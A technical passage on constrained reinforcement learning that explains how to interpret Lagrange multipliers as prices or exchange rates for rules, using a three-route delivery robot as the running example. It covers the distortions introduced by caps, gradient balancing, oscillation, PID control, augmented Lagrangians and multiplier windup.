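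Discounting also matters when the benefit of a violation comes before the harm. Suppose a shortcut saves time now, and the cost signal records the harm 200 steps later. With γ = 0.99, that harm counts for 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13, of its undiscounted value. A price of 6 then deters the robot only if the time saved is worth less than about 0.8 reward units.

### Caps and added penalties

Many implementations cap λ, often to stop it building up during a long violation. Spoor and colleagues cap it at 100 in one of their two update methods. Belouadah and colleagues need a cap for their convergence proof, and their bound on the number of training steps rises steeply with the cap.

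A λ that sits at its cap is at best a lower bound on the price. If the three-route robot has a budget of 0.25 and λ can't exceed 4, it takes route B on every trip and commits 0.5 violations, twice the budget. The logged λ settles at 4, but the price of meeting the budget is 6. A floor can make the logged λ too high. With a budget of 3, the rule doesn't reduce the robot's reward, so the price is 0, but with a floor of 1 the logged λ would be 1.

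The logged λ can also leave out part of the penalty. Whenever the system is over budget, *CSPO* adds a term to λ equal to the size of the violation, times a setting α between 0 and 1, divided by the squared length of the cost gradient. The cost gradient is the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises cost fastest, and its length measures how fast. Suppose α is 0.3, the value Belouadah and colleagues used for navigation tasks, the robot is 10 violations over budget, and the gradient has length 2. The extra term is 0.3 × 10/4 = 0.75, so if the log gives λ = 0.5, the weight on a violation is really 1.25. The extra term vanishes once the system complies, so the λ logged at the end of a successful run is the full weight.

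### Gradient balancing

The hardest conversion comes from a scheme that Stooke and colleagues introduced so that one set of multiplier settings would work across many tasks. At every update, the code computes

β = length of the reward gradient / length of the cost gradient

and multiplies the cost gradient by β. The policy then moves in the direction

(1 − u) × reward gradient − u × β × cost gradient

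where u is the effective weight λ/(1 + λ). The ratio of the two coefficients is λβ, so that is the price. Spoor and colleagues use this scheme for every policy they train, and smooth β with a moving average.

The price now changes at every update, even if λ is constant. If λ stays at 1 and the gradients have lengths 3 and 0.5, the price is 6. If the lengths later become 1.2 and 0.6, the price is 2.

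The problem gets worse at the end of training because, as Stooke and colleagues remark, the scheme pushes λ* towards 1. At a solution where the rule binds, the reward gradient must equal the price times the cost gradient, since otherwise a small change to the policy would gain reward without raising cost. The price is therefore β, the ratio of the reward gradient's length to the cost gradient's length. The price is also λβ, so λ must be 1. A run that converges perfectly would log λ = 1 whether the rule barely reduces the return or removes most of it. The price could then be recovered only from β, which a developer may not have saved.

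The same experiment with rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10 confirms this. With balancing switched on, the curves for return, cost and λ were nearly identical in all three runs, although the prices in each run's reward units differed by up to a factor of 100. This consistency is useful to developers when tuning.

Even a fixed λ is not a fixed price under this scheme. With exact gradients, holding λ at 0.5 would make the cost term half as long as the reward term everywhere on the frontier, so the policy would keep moving towards more reward and more violations until it reached the unconstrained optimum. Spoor and colleagues instead found a gradual trade-off when they trained policies at 25 fixed values of λ from 0.1 to 10. A likely reason is that real gradients are noisy estimates, and noise makes them longer. If noise dominates both lengths, β mostly reflects how noisy the two estimates are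 and behaves more like an ordinary conversion factor. In that case, only the product λβ is still a good estimate of the price, because β alone no longer is.

### Exchange rates between rules

With several rules, each rule's multiplier converts to a price separately. The price of rule 1 is λ1 × a/b1 and the price of rule 2 is λ2 × a/b2. Dividing the first price by the second gives an implied exchange rate, the number of violations of rule 2 that equal one violation of rule 1 in lost reward. The reward scale a cancels, so this ratio is easier to recover than either price.

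Suppose a robot must stay out of a pedestrian zone and must not block a wheelchair ramp, and has four routes:

| Route | Return | Zone violations | Ramp violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks both rules | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Breaks the zone rule | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Breaks the ramp rule | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Breaks neither | 2 | 0 | 0 |

With a zone budget of 0.5 and a ramp budget of 0.25, the best policy takes the zone route on half of trips and splits the rest evenly between the ramp route and the clean one, for an average return of 5.5. The price of a zone violation is 7 − 2 = 5, and the price of a ramp violation is 6 − 2 = 4. So, for small changes, four extra zone violations are worth as much as five extra ramp violations. If the designer raises the zone budget by 0.04 and lowers the ramp budget by 0.05, the best return is still 5.5.

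If the budgets are loosened to 0.75 and 0.5, the robot takes the route that breaks both rules on a quarter of its trips. The prices fall to 4 and 3, and the exchange rate goes from 5:4 to 4:3, even though the routes and rules are the same. The rate depends on where the budgets fall on the frontier, so two systems with different budgets can log different exchange rates between the same two rules.

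### Overlapping rules

The example works because some routes break one rule without the other. If no route does, the ratio has no fixed value. Go back to the three-route robot with its budget of 0.25, and suppose the designer has accidentally written the rule twice, once as "stay out of the pedestrian zone" and once as "don't drive where people walk". Both count the same violations on every route. The policy then maximises

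return − (λ1 + λ2) × cost

plus a constant, and the solution requires only that λ1 + λ2 = 6. The pairs (6, 0), (3, 3) and (1, 5) are all correct.

The logged pair of multipliers depends on their step sizes and starting values. With small, equal step sizes and both multipliers starting at zero, dual ascent raises them to 3 and 3. If the first multiplier's step size is five times larger, they reach 5 and 1. If instead the second multiplier starts at 4, they reach 1 and 5. A developer could therefore report that either rule is worth five times as much as the other, even though the two rules are identical.

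A rule can have a price of zero and still be necessary. If the budgets are 0.25 for the first wording and 0.3 for the second, only the stricter limit has any effect, so the second multiplier falls to zero. Swapping the budgets swaps the prices. If the budgets are equal, loosening one alone gains no reward because the other still holds, while tightening one alone loses 6 units of reward per violation. Each wording's price can then be any number from 0 to 6, as at a corner of the frontier.

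Separate prices can be ambiguous even when the rules aren't exact copies. If a second rule counts half as many violations as the first on every route, and has half the budget, training determines only that λ1 + λ2/2 = 6, so the second rule's price could be anything from 0 to 12. Moral rules often overlap like this. A robot that frightens pedestrians is usually also driving too close to them, so separate prices for "don't frighten people" and "keep your distance" may depend more on step sizes than on either rule. Adding up the prices of rules that the system always breaks together is safer than comparing them.

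### Merging rules into one cost

A designer can avoid the ambiguity by combining the rules into a single cost before training, with hand-chosen weights and one multiplier for the total. Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026) do this for simulated trolley problems in *MoralityGym*. They rank the moral norms and derive weights that make a small improvement on a higher norm outweigh everything below it. In one scenario, a trolley will kill five people unless the agent diverts it towards three others or pushes a bystander into its path. The norm against causing harm by a personal act, such as pushing, ranks first with a weight of 200, and the norm of minimising deaths has a weight of 1.

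λ now prices only the bundle. A push costs 200 units. Each death costs one fifth of a unit, because the cost counts deaths as a share of the five possible. One push therefore weighs as much as 1,000 deaths, whatever λ turns out to be.

Rosen and colleagues also let the code divide the total by the sum of the weights, 201, which makes budgets hard to judge. Letting all five people die then counts as 1/201, or about 0.005. A budget of 0.01 limits pushing to about 1% of episodes, but the agent could let five people die in every episode and use only about half the budget. Separate budgets for the two norms would make this visible, but would bring back the difficulties of separate multipliers.

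### Conflicting rules and multipliers that sum to one

Some sets of rules can't be satisfied together. Suppose every available route either crosses the pedestrian zone once or blocks the ramp once, and both budgets are 0.25. The two costs always add up to 1, which is 0.5 more than the budgets allow, so dual ascent raises the multipliers forever. The robot takes whichever route has the lower penalty, which keeps the gap between the multipliers bounded as they grow. Their ratio therefore approaches 1, even if one route is much faster. If avoiding one zone crossing meant blocking the ramp twice, the ratio of the zone multiplier to the ramp multiplier would approach 2. The limiting ratio shows how violations of one rule trade against violations of the other, but it doesn't depend on the task reward, so the multipliers are no longer prices.

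They can also wreck training. Roy and colleagues gave an agent the impossible rule of never touching the ground for 7.5 million steps, and then replaced it with a feasible one. The multiplier grew throughout the impossible phase, the network that predicts future outcomes diverged, and performance collapsed. Their remedy is to normalise the multipliers so that they and the weight on reward, λ0, always sum to one:

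λk = exp(zk) / (exp(a0) + exp(z1) + … + exp(zK))

Training adjusts one number z for each rule, and the constant a0 stands for the main task. The normalised version stayed stable in the same experiment.

With several rules, the price of rule k is λk/λ0, where λ0 is the weight on reward. If the weights are 0.1 for reward, 0.6 for the first rule and 0.3 for the second, the prices are 6 and 3. If the second rule becomes harder to meet and its price rises to 13, the weights become 0.05, 0.3 and 0.65. The first rule's logged multiplier has halved, but its price is still 6. A fall in a rule's normalised multiplier over time therefore may not mean that its price has fallen.

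Roy and colleagues keep each z at zero or above, so the price, exp(zk − a0), can never fall below exp(−a0). With a0 = 0, even a rule that doesn't restrict the system at all has a price of at least one reward unit per unit of cost.

With normalised multipliers and five rules at once, the agent learned to satisfy every rule but failed at its navigation task, partly because so little weight remained for reward. Roy and colleagues added a sixth requirement, that the agent reach its goal in 99% of episodes, and used this requirement's multiplier in place of λ0 whenever it was larger. This worked, but a rule's price is now its multiplier divided by the larger of λ0 and the success multiplier. If λ0 is 0.05 and the rule's multiplier and the success multiplier are both 0.3, the price is 0.3/0.3 = 1, while λk/λ0 would give 6.

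### What a log has to record

If the necessary numbers are missing, a developer can still estimate the price much as Rawat did for the engine, by training at two nearby budgets and comparing the raw returns and costs. Spoor and colleagues read the trade-off from the slope of return against cost in this way. It takes many runs, because the return varies from one run to the next and a small difference between budgets is easily lost in that variation. Recovering the price from a single run requires the log to contain, for each update:

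- the multiplier of every rule before and after any cap, floor or normalisation, and the weight on reward;
- the scales in force at that moment, including the divisors of reward and cost, the standard deviations of the advantages, and β if the code balances gradients;
- any penalty that the code adds to λ during a violation;
- the cost that enters the policy's update and the cost that enters λ's update, with their discount factors and the episode length;
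- the return and each rule's violations in raw units, next to the budgets, and how often the system breaks two rules together.

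## How oscillation changes the weight a rule receives

Converting a logged λ into an exchange rate assumes that λ has settled, but in many training runs it never does. It repeatedly overshoots and falls back too far, while violations rise and fall slightly out of step with it. The same rule therefore weighs heavily in one stretch of training and lightly in the next. The dual ascent update causes this oscillation, and the three-route robot example shows how.

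### Why dual ascent cycles

With a budget of 0.25 violations per trip, the robot's best policy takes route B (return 8, 0.5 violations) and route C (return 5, none) equally often. Suppose it chooses B with probability p and C otherwise. Its return is 5 + 3p and its cost is 0.5p, so the penalised objective rises with p at a rate of 3 − 0.5λ. Gradient methods change p in small steps proportional to that rate. If x is the excess cost, meaning cost minus budget, then

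x′ = −k(λ − 6)

where x′ is the change in x per update and k depends on the policy's step size. The excess falls while λ is above the price of 6 and rises while λ is below it. Dual ascent changes the multiplier by

λ′ = K_I × x

where K_I is the step size η under its control-theory name. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

x″ + k × K_I × x = 0

This is the equation of a weight bouncing on a spring without friction, so the excess cost oscillates forever. If k = 0.001 and K_I = 0.1, and the robot starts on budget with λ = 5, the multiplier swings between 5 and 7 and the cost swings between 0.15 and 0.35. Each cycle takes about 628 updates. The two swings are a quarter of a cycle apart, so the cost peaks when λ is 6 and is back on budget when λ reaches 7.

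Control engineers call such a rule an integral controller, because λ is a running total of past errors. Stooke and colleagues made this connection for constrained reinforcement learning in 2020, and found the same quarter-cycle lag in the training curves of a simulated four-legged robot. John Platt and Alan Barr had analysed the oscillation in 1987 in neural systems that solve constrained problems. They showed that these systems behave like an oscillator whose friction comes from the curvature of the objective and the constraint, and settle if this friction acts in every direction.

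Nothing damps the three-route robot's oscillation because its return and cost are both linear in p. The best policy also has to mix two others on straight stretches of the frontier. Dual ascent is therefore most likely to cycle at the budgets that require a randomised policy.

On a curved frontier, the policy's own response adds a friction term a × x′ to the equation, and the swings disappear if K_I is no larger than a²/(4k). This helps explain why convergence proofs have the multiplier change more slowly than the policy, the two-timescale method that Borkar and Tessler used. A slow λ is also a better exchange rate, because a policy that keeps up with it is always close to the best one for the current λ. But Stooke and colleagues point out that training may pass through many violating policies before the penalty takes full effect. On a straight frontier a is zero, so slowing the multiplier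 only makes the swings worse. Cutting K_I from 0.1 to 0.025 doubles the length of the robot's cycle and widens the cost swing to between 0.05 and 0.45.

Real training moves in discrete steps, which can make the swings grow. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) analyzes a problem of the same form as the robot's. If the policy and the multiplier are each updated using the other's previous value, every update multiplies their distance from the solution by slightly more than one. For the robot, each cycle is about 3% wider than the last. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues, 2024) builds on earlier work, which reports that the swings stay bounded on such problems if λ is updated first and the policy is then updated using the new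 λ.

### Time average and last policy

Over a full cycle the excess cost returns to its starting value, so x′ averages zero and, by the first equation, λ averages exactly 6. λ also returns to its starting value, so the excess averages zero. Both averages are correct, even though the robot never has λ = 6 and zero excess at the same time.

The same happens if the robot retrains fully between updates. With K_I = 1 and λ at 5.9, the robot takes B, exceeds the budget by 0.25, and λ rises to 6.15. It then takes C, which is 0.25 under budget, and λ returns to 5.9. The robot alternates between B and C, with an average cost of 0.25 and an average λ of 6.025.

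A developer who wants to use this average as an exchange rate should leave out the initial climb, cover whole cycles, and convert each λ with the scales in force at that update before averaging. Strict budgets also need smaller steps. If the budget were 0.05, one use of B would raise λ by 0.45 and each use of C would lower it by 0.05. A cycle that starts at 5.98 would have one B and nine Cs, with an average λ of about 6.2. Reducing K_I reduces the error proportionally.

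A developer normally deploys only the last policy, so averages over training don't help the people who meet the robot. If training stops just after λ has dipped below 6, that policy is B, which is over budget. If it stops one update later, the policy is C, which is stricter than the budget requires. In the smooth version, half of all stopping points leave the robot over budget, and a quarter leave it above 0.32 violations per trip. A developer can't detect this from the final λ. Because of the quarter-cycle lag, a run that ends with λ at exactly 6 has produced either the policy with the most violations in the cycle or the most over-cautious one.

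An oscillating λ is a poor measure of the rule's moral weight. Suppose the robot could also use an alley that saves 6.5 units of reward per violation. Training encourages the alley while λ is 5 and discourages it while λ is 7, although neither the rule nor the harm has changed. Whether the deployed robot uses the alley depends on the number of training updates, which has nothing to do with how much the rule matters.

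A developer could save the policies from a whole cycle and draw one at random for each trip, which would reproduce the correct mixture. Drawing one policy per robot would also meet the budget across a fleet, but some streets would then always get a robot that commits twice the permitted violations. Averaging the networks' parameters is no substitute, because a policy halfway between two others need not behave like a mixture of them. The state-augmented method of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead keeps the dual update running after deployment, so the oscillation produces the mixture. For language models, Li and colleagues note that companies deploy the last model from training, so a guarantee about averages is often not enough.

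### Adding friction with PI and PID control

The standard cure for an oscillating integral controller is to let λ respond to the current error as well as the accumulated one:

λ = K_P × x + K_I × (sum of past x)

This is proportional-integral, or PI, control. The change in λ is now K_P × x′ + K_I × x, and the equation for the excess cost becomes

x″ + k × K_P × x′ + k × K_I × x = 0

The proportional term damps the swings. In the robot example, K_P = 20 is the smallest value that removes them entirely. Starting again from λ = 5, the cost rises to about 0.29 after 100 updates and then returns to 0.25 without dipping below it. The proportional term is zero when the robot is on budget, so λ still settles at 6 and is still the exchange rate between the constraint and reward.

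A proportional term alone can't hold λ above zero unless the constraint stays violated. *Predictive Lagrangian Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes penalty methods as proportional control, so they share this weakness. With K_P = 100 and no integral term, λ can stay at 6 only if the robot is permanently 0.06 over budget. The integral term removes that leftover violation.

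Stooke and colleagues also add a derivative term, which makes the method PID control. The term raises λ when cost has risen since the last update and ignores falls in cost, so λ can increase before the robot exceeds the budget. As a result, a rule whose budget is loose enough to have a price of zero may still get a positive λ whenever its cost is rising.

Their experiments show that a faster integral controller isn't enough. They trained the four-legged robot to press buttons while avoiding hazards, with a cost limit of 200 per episode. Raising K_I from 0.001 to 0.1 removed the swings in cost, but the effective weight λ/(1 + λ) then jumped between its extremes from one update to the next, and the long-run return fell. The spring equation predicts that smaller cost swings come with relatively larger λ swings, because the ratio of the two is √(k/K_I), which shrinks as K_I rises. Adding a proportional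 term with K_I at 0.001 damped most of the cost swings, held the weight fairly steady and kept the return high.

Sohrabi and colleagues put a moving average on the proportional term. Their version raises λ faster than dual ascent does when violations are worse than their recent average, and more slowly when violations are improving. If violations fall quickly enough, λ drops while the system is still breaking the rule. Momentum, a common way to speed up ordinary training, has the opposite effect on λ, raising it most while compliance is improving.

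One of their tests is especially relevant to prices, because they could compare λ with the correct value. The task was to separate two kinds of flower with a straight boundary, with one constraint per training example to keep it a minimum distance from the boundary. They tuned each update rule to get as close as possible to the optimal multipliers within 5,000 steps. Only the PI rule reached them, while dual ascent, momentum and the Adam optimiser kept oscillating. Every method that didn't diverge still classified all the flowers correctly, so a system can behave well while its multipliers are wrong.

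Over-enforcement can also reduce performance. Sohrabi and colleagues trained an image classifier and allowed it to use at most 30% of each layer they constrained. Dual ascent left those layers between 5 and 28 percentage points under the limit, and test accuracy was 84.1%. With PI control, every layer ended within two percentage points of the limit, and accuracy was 86.2%. Proportional control is sensitive to noise, however. With K_P = 20, an error of 0.1 in the measured constraint violation moves λ by 2. In a fairness task with ten constraints, the PI rule made the multipliers unstable until Sohrabi and colleagues heavily smoothed the proportional term.

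Other comparisons are less favourable to PID. *Saute RL* (2022), which presents a method that tracks the remaining safety budget as part of the system's state, reports no significant difference between PID and plain dual ascent, even after considerable tuning. In a driving task, the average cost was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 without, but the worst 1% of episodes cost at least 83 with PID and 64 without. *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Dai, Ji and colleagues, compares the two on eight simulated tasks. Both kept average cost within the limit on all eight, and the plain method earned the higher return on five. PID control clearly can damp oscillation, but whether it does so on a new task depends on three settings that the developer has to tune.

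Zhang, Yuan and colleagues replace the PID rule with model predictive control, which chooses λ by forecasting violations over several future updates. On classical control tasks, the region in which the controller could keep the system safe was up to 7.2% larger than with PID, at a similar reward. Their theory assumes that the best policy's cost falls strictly as λ rises. The three-route robot violates this assumption because its cost stays at 0.5 for every λ between 4/3 and 6, then drops to zero. No λ makes a fully retrained robot reach a cost of 0.25, even with accurate forecasts.

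### Disturbance rejection

Active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), another method from engineering, estimates the disturbances affecting the cost and includes that estimate in λ. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to constrained reinforcement learning. The method treats noise, changes in the policy and every other unknown influence on cost as a single disturbance, which it estimates continuously from the measured cost and its rate of change. Dual ascent and PID control are special cases of the method's update.

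They also change the target, starting it at the system's initial cost and lowering it smoothly to the budget d instead of enforcing d from the first update. This affects early values of λ. Suppose the three-route robot starts on route A with 2 violations per trip, and the target falls at a rate setting of 0.1 per update. The target stays above 0.5 for about 34 updates, and on that part of the frontier a violation is worth 4/3, not 6. A λ from this period is at best the exchange rate for a looser rule than the one the designer wrote.

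Their first experiment measured violations during training. They tested four standard learning algorithms with each of three update rules on two simulated tasks, one in which a car pushes an object and one in which a racecar drives to goals. The table gives the share of training in which cost exceeded the limit, for four of the eight combinations of algorithm and task.

| Learning algorithm and task | Dual ascent | PID | Disturbance rejection |
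|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, racecar | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| TRPO, racecar | 64% | 49% | 34% |
| TD3, pushing car | 81% | 70% | 41% |
| DDPG, racecar | 71% | 72% | 68% |

The improvement is large in most rows but close to zero in the last. The runs also varied a lot. The three PPO figures have standard deviations of around 20 points, and in a separate comparison on the same task, the TRPO baseline with dual ascent exceeded the limit 87% of the time rather than the 64% here.

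In follow-up tests on the racecar with PPO, removing the gradual target raised the share of training spent over the limit from 33% to 65%, so much of the improvement comes from introducing the limit gradually. The researchers also lowered one of the controller's gains from 1 to 0.1 to 0.01, and the share fell from 70% to 33% to 20%. They count this as robustness because all three shares are below the 79% under PID control, but a developer who set the gain to 1 would lose most of the benefit.

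Their second experiment scored the trained policies, which matters more for deployment. On a simulated swimmer, policies trained with PPO and PID control exceeded the limit 28% of the time, against 14% with disturbance rejection, and the returns were nearly equal (30.1 and 29.4). With TRPO, disturbance rejection lowered the rate from 38% to 12% and raised the return from 28.7 to 36.3. Both experiments measure compliance, so they are good evidence that the final policy depends less on when training stops, but they don't test whether the final λ is closer to the shadow price.

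### Weight that the log leaves out

Another way to add friction is to penalise the square of the excess cost. The result is an *augmented Lagrangian*, and the policy then maximises

return − λ × x − (σ/2) × x²

where σ sets the strength of the extra penalty. A small increase in cost now lowers the objective at a rate of λ + σ × x, so this sum is the weight on a violation. Dai and colleagues show that near the solution the excess is approximately (λ* − λ)/σ. For the three-route robot with σ = 20 and a logged λ of 4, the excess is 2/20 = 0.1. The weight is 4 + 20 × 0.1 = 6, the correct price, of which the log contains only two-thirds. Dai and colleagues then add σ × x to λ after each policy update, which takes the robot's λ from 4 to 6 in a single step. Once the run has settled the excess is zero, and the logged λ is the full price again.

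The squared term also removes the robot's indifference at the correct price. At λ = 6 and σ = 20, B and C are each worth 5.875 and the even mixture is worth 6.5, because the squared term is zero only for the mixture. The penalty applies to the average cost, not the cost of each trip, so it rewards the robot for randomising.

Centorrino, Hoteit and colleagues (2026) prove in *SPPID* that adding a proportional term to λ amounts to training on an augmented Lagrangian, provided the policy and the multiplier change continuously instead of in steps. Two programs could therefore train a robot in nearly the same way but log different values of λ. In the state just described, PI code would log 6, because its λ already includes the proportional part, while augmented-Lagrangian code would log 4.

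Belouadah and colleagues derive the extra term that *CSPO* adds to λ during violations from the smallest change in the policy's parameters that would bring the system back to the budget, and aim for a fraction α of that change. The term is inversely proportional to the square of the cost gradient's length, so the same violation gets 16 times as much extra weight when the gradient has length 0.5 as when it has length 2. The weight on equal amounts of wrongdoing thus depends on how strongly the network's parameters affect cost at that moment. Belouadah and colleagues prove that the constrained problem keeps the same solutions, so this affects the path of training but not its ideal end point.

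The next table compares what these methods log while λ is still oscillating. It assumes that the policy responds smoothly, as the robot's policy does in the spring equation.

| Method | Weight on a violation | Logged λ while over budget | Average logged λ over whole cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual ascent | λ | full weight | equals the price |
| PI control | λ, including the proportional part | full weight | equals the price |
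| Augmented Lagrangian | λ + σx | too low | equals the price |
| *CSPO* | λ + αx/(gradient length)² while x > 0 | too low | below the price |

Only the total weight on a rule, which is λ plus the penalty's contribution, has to average out to the exchange rate. The squared penalty adds weight when the robot is over budget and removes it when the robot is under, so its contributions cancel over a cycle. *CSPO* only adds weight, so the logged λ has to settle lower to compensate. Averaging λ while *CSPO* is still oscillating will therefore underestimate the exchange rate.

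A single λ can also hide differences between situations. In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to output a separate multiplier for each state, because they want a system to be safe from every starting state, not only on average. Oscillation is worse here because a network generalises. Raising the multiplier at a hazard also raises it in safe places nearby, and later training elsewhere can erase a penalty that is still needed. To counter this, they use the squared penalty and train the network to match a fixed target for each state's multiplier, equal to the full weight λ + σx, or zero if that is negative. The logged multipliers therefore follow the full weight, provided the network fits its targets well.

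### Guarantees for the last policy

None of the damping methods above comes with a general proof that the final policy of a neural network is close to optimal. Li and colleagues get nearer to one with an *optimistic* method, in which the policy and the multiplier both respond to a prediction of the other's next move. Sohrabi and colleagues observe that the simplest optimistic rule for λ is PI control with K_P equal to K_I:

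λ ← λ + K_I × (2 × current excess − previous excess)

If the excess was 0.06 at the last update and is 0.1 now, λ changes as though the excess were already 0.14. This damps the swings only slightly. In the robot example it corresponds to K_P = 0.1, whereas removing the swings takes K_P = 20.

The proof by Li and colleagues assumes strict feasibility, bounded rewards, and a reference policy that gives every possible response some probability. If training can choose any policy, the last policy and multiplier converge to the optimal solution. With a neural network, the last policy only gets within some distance of the optimum, and that distance grows with estimation error and with how poorly the network can represent the ideal policy.

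The guarantee is for a problem with a *regularised* objective. It subtracts β times a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, so that each λ has a single best policy and indifference disappears. It also changes the price. Suppose the three-route robot's reference policy takes B on 90% of trips and C on 10%, and never takes A, which leaves A out of the problem. The best regularised policy for a given λ takes the two routes in the ratio

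B : C = 9 × exp((3 − 0.5λ)/β)

The budget of 0.25 requires a ratio of 1, so

λ = 6 + 2β × ln 9

With β = 0.1, λ is about 6.4, and with β = 1 it is about 10.4. The routes, the rule and the budget are the same as before, and the final policy is still an even mixture of B and C. At β = 1, about 4.4 of λ comes from moving the robot away from habits it had before training on the rule began. A reference policy that favoured C would bring λ below 6, and one that favoured neither B nor C would leave it at 6. In a regularised system, the final λ can therefore be stable and correct for the problem that training solved, and still partly reflect how the system behaved beforehand.

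## How accumulated violations inflate the multiplier

Past behaviour can distort λ even without regularisation, because λ is a running total of excesses over the budget. An early violation therefore counts as much as a recent one until the system has stayed under budget long enough to cancel it.

Accumulating violations can cause what control engineers call *windup*. Suppose a thermostat adds up how far a room is below its target temperature and uses the total to set the boiler's power. On a cold morning the boiler reaches full power, but the total keeps growing. When the room is finally warm, the boiler stays on until the total has run down, and the room overheats. In constrained reinforcement learning, a slow policy response can cause the same problem, because λ keeps rising while the policy is still adjusting to it.

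### Fifty updates on the wrong route

Suppose the three-route robot has a budget of 0.25 violations per trip, a step size η of 0.1, and a λ that starts at zero. It learns slowly and stays on route A for 50 updates. Each trip brings 2 violations, 1.75 over budget, so λ rises by 0.175 per update and reaches 8.75. The robot then switches to route C, where it commits no violations. This is only 0.25 under budget, so λ falls by 0.025 per update and takes 110 updates to return to 6. During that time the robot earns a reward of 5 per trip, although the budget allows 6.5.

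λ climbs seven times faster than it falls because the robot can exceed its budget by 1.75 but can't undershoot it by more than 0.25. With a budget of 0.05, each update on route A would take 39 clean updates to undo. Windup therefore lasts longest under the strictest rules.

Dividing λ by η gives the total excess so far. With η = 0.1, the correct value of 6 corresponds to 60 violations over budget, and dual ascent can't get from zero to 6 without them. Even a robot that responded to λ at once would commit these 60 violations. It would leave route A after 8 updates and then spend 184 updates on route B, slightly over budget each time. The slow robot accumulates 87.5 excess violations, then works off the surplus of 27.5 by being stricter than the rule requires. This later strictness offsets the surplus in the average over training, but it does not necessarily benefit the people whom the robot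 endangered in the first 50 updates.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the multiplier "a learned price of constraint violation". This describes a settled λ well. At 8.75, the robot's λ is almost 50% too high, even though neither the routes nor the rule has changed.

Windup also distorts the exchange rate between rules. In the four-route example, the correct multiplier was 5 for a zone violation and 4 for a ramp violation. If the ramp multiplier winds up to 8.75 while the zone multiplier stays at 5, a ramp violation is treated as 1.75 times as bad as a zone violation, instead of 0.8 times. *Online Resource Allocation With General Constraints* (2026), a theoretical paper on repeated decisions under limits, describes a related problem in which a policy can satisfy one constraint by such a wide margin that the gain in the Lagrangian outweighs a violation of another.

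### Long safe periods

A long period of compliance causes the opposite error, leaving λ too low. Suppose roadworks close routes A and B, so the robot has to take route C. λ falls from 6 to zero in 240 updates. Zero is correct while the roadworks last, because following the rule then loses the robot no reward. When the roads reopen, the correct value is 6 again, but λ is still zero. Even a robot that responds at once then commits another 60 violations over budget before λ climbs back to 6.

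While λ is zero, nothing in the updates preserves what the system had learned about avoiding violations. Hou, Chen and Rui (2026) report in *BCPPO* that, over 25 runs on five simulated tasks, λ was above zero in 14.2% of policy updates on average, and on one walking task in only 0.1%. Their method adds a penalty for actions whose predicted cost differs between several separately trained predictors, but it multiplies the whole cost term by λ, so the penalty also had no effect when λ was zero. They acknowledge this limitation and suggest a separate constraint that stays active when λ is zero.

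### Zero tolerance

At d = 0, dual ascent can only raise λ. Suppose the robot has learned to take route C but still tries actions at random to explore, which sends it down route B on one trip in 50. The average cost is 0.01, and λ rises by 0.001 per update. If λ has reached 6, another 100,000 updates take it to 106, and 200,000 take it to 206. The final value is the number of violations in the whole run multiplied by η, so it depends on how long training lasted and how much the robot explored, but not on how much reward it gives up by complying.

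This inflation can ruin the robot's performance on its task, even though every λ of at least 6 is in theory valid for a prohibition. If the code divides the objective by 1 + λ, a λ of 106 leaves the reward with less than 1% of the weight, so training does little to improve the robot's deliveries.

*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) tests this on a simulated car that drives to goals. The method's constraint measures only the excess over the budget, which is never negative, so its multiplier can't fall unless the designer adds a small tolerance. With a budget of zero and no tolerance, the trained car had a return of 13.3 and a constraint cost of 0.8. With a tolerance of 0.0001, it had a return of 28.4 and a cost of 1.8. A tolerance of 0.000001 gave an intermediate result. The paper calls the car without tolerance overly conservative. That judgement is debatable for a moral prohibition,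 since neither car met the budget and the car with the tolerance broke the rule more than twice as much.

Lowering the cost limit below zero doesn't help. *AutoCost* (2023) compared negative limits with a limit of zero for a standard Lagrangian method and found no real difference. With a limit of −1, even a robot that commits no violations is always one over the limit, so λ rises by η at every update and measures only how long training has run.

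### Rules that no policy can meet

While route C is closed, the robot cannot meet the budget of 0.25, so λ grows by 0.025 per update. If λ starts at 6 and the closure lasts 1,000 updates, it ends at 31. Once route C reopens, the robot needs another 1,000 updates of complete obedience to bring λ back to 6. Roy and colleagues trained an agent under an impossible rule, and it fared worse than the robot because its performance collapsed.

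In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for a heat pump in a simulated Brussels house to use as little energy as possible while never letting the temperature leave a comfort band. No controller could avoid every violation, because the house has no cooling and an episode can start with the temperature already outside the band. They set the budget to zero and capped λ at 100. In all ten runs λ finished at the cap, fifty times the largest fixed penalty weight they tried for comparison (the weights ranged from 0.02 to 2).

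The researchers chose the cap of 100, and with a cap of 1,000, λ would presumably have finished at 1,000. Once λ stays at its cap, the constrained method is the same as training with a fixed penalty of 100, and Liebeskind and colleagues trained ordinary penalised controllers at that weight to compare the two. A positive budget, large enough to cover the discomfort that no controller can prevent, would have let λ settle. It would also have been a different rule, because somebody would have had to decide how much discomfort the residents should accept.

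### Floors and caps

The simplest way to limit windup, already part of the dual ascent rule, is to keep λ from falling below zero. Without this floor, 1,000 updates of roadworks would take the robot's λ from 6 to −19, and training would then reward each violation with 19 units. In plain dual ascent, the floor also prevents hidden build-up, because λ is the running total. PI and PID code often stores the total separately, and that total then needs its own floor. Stooke and colleagues put a floor on both the total and λ.

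A cap likewise limits the multiplier from above, and the upper bound implied by strict feasibility suggests how high to set it. The formula for that bound uses V(d), which the designer doesn't know, but the return without the rule can replace it because it is never smaller. For the robot that return is 10, so with route C as the compliant policy, a cap of (10 − 5)/0.25 = 20 can't be too low. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) gives a version of the bound for several rules. If the reward per step is at most 1, the optimal multipliers add up to no more than the episode length divided by the margin by which some policy satisfies every rule.

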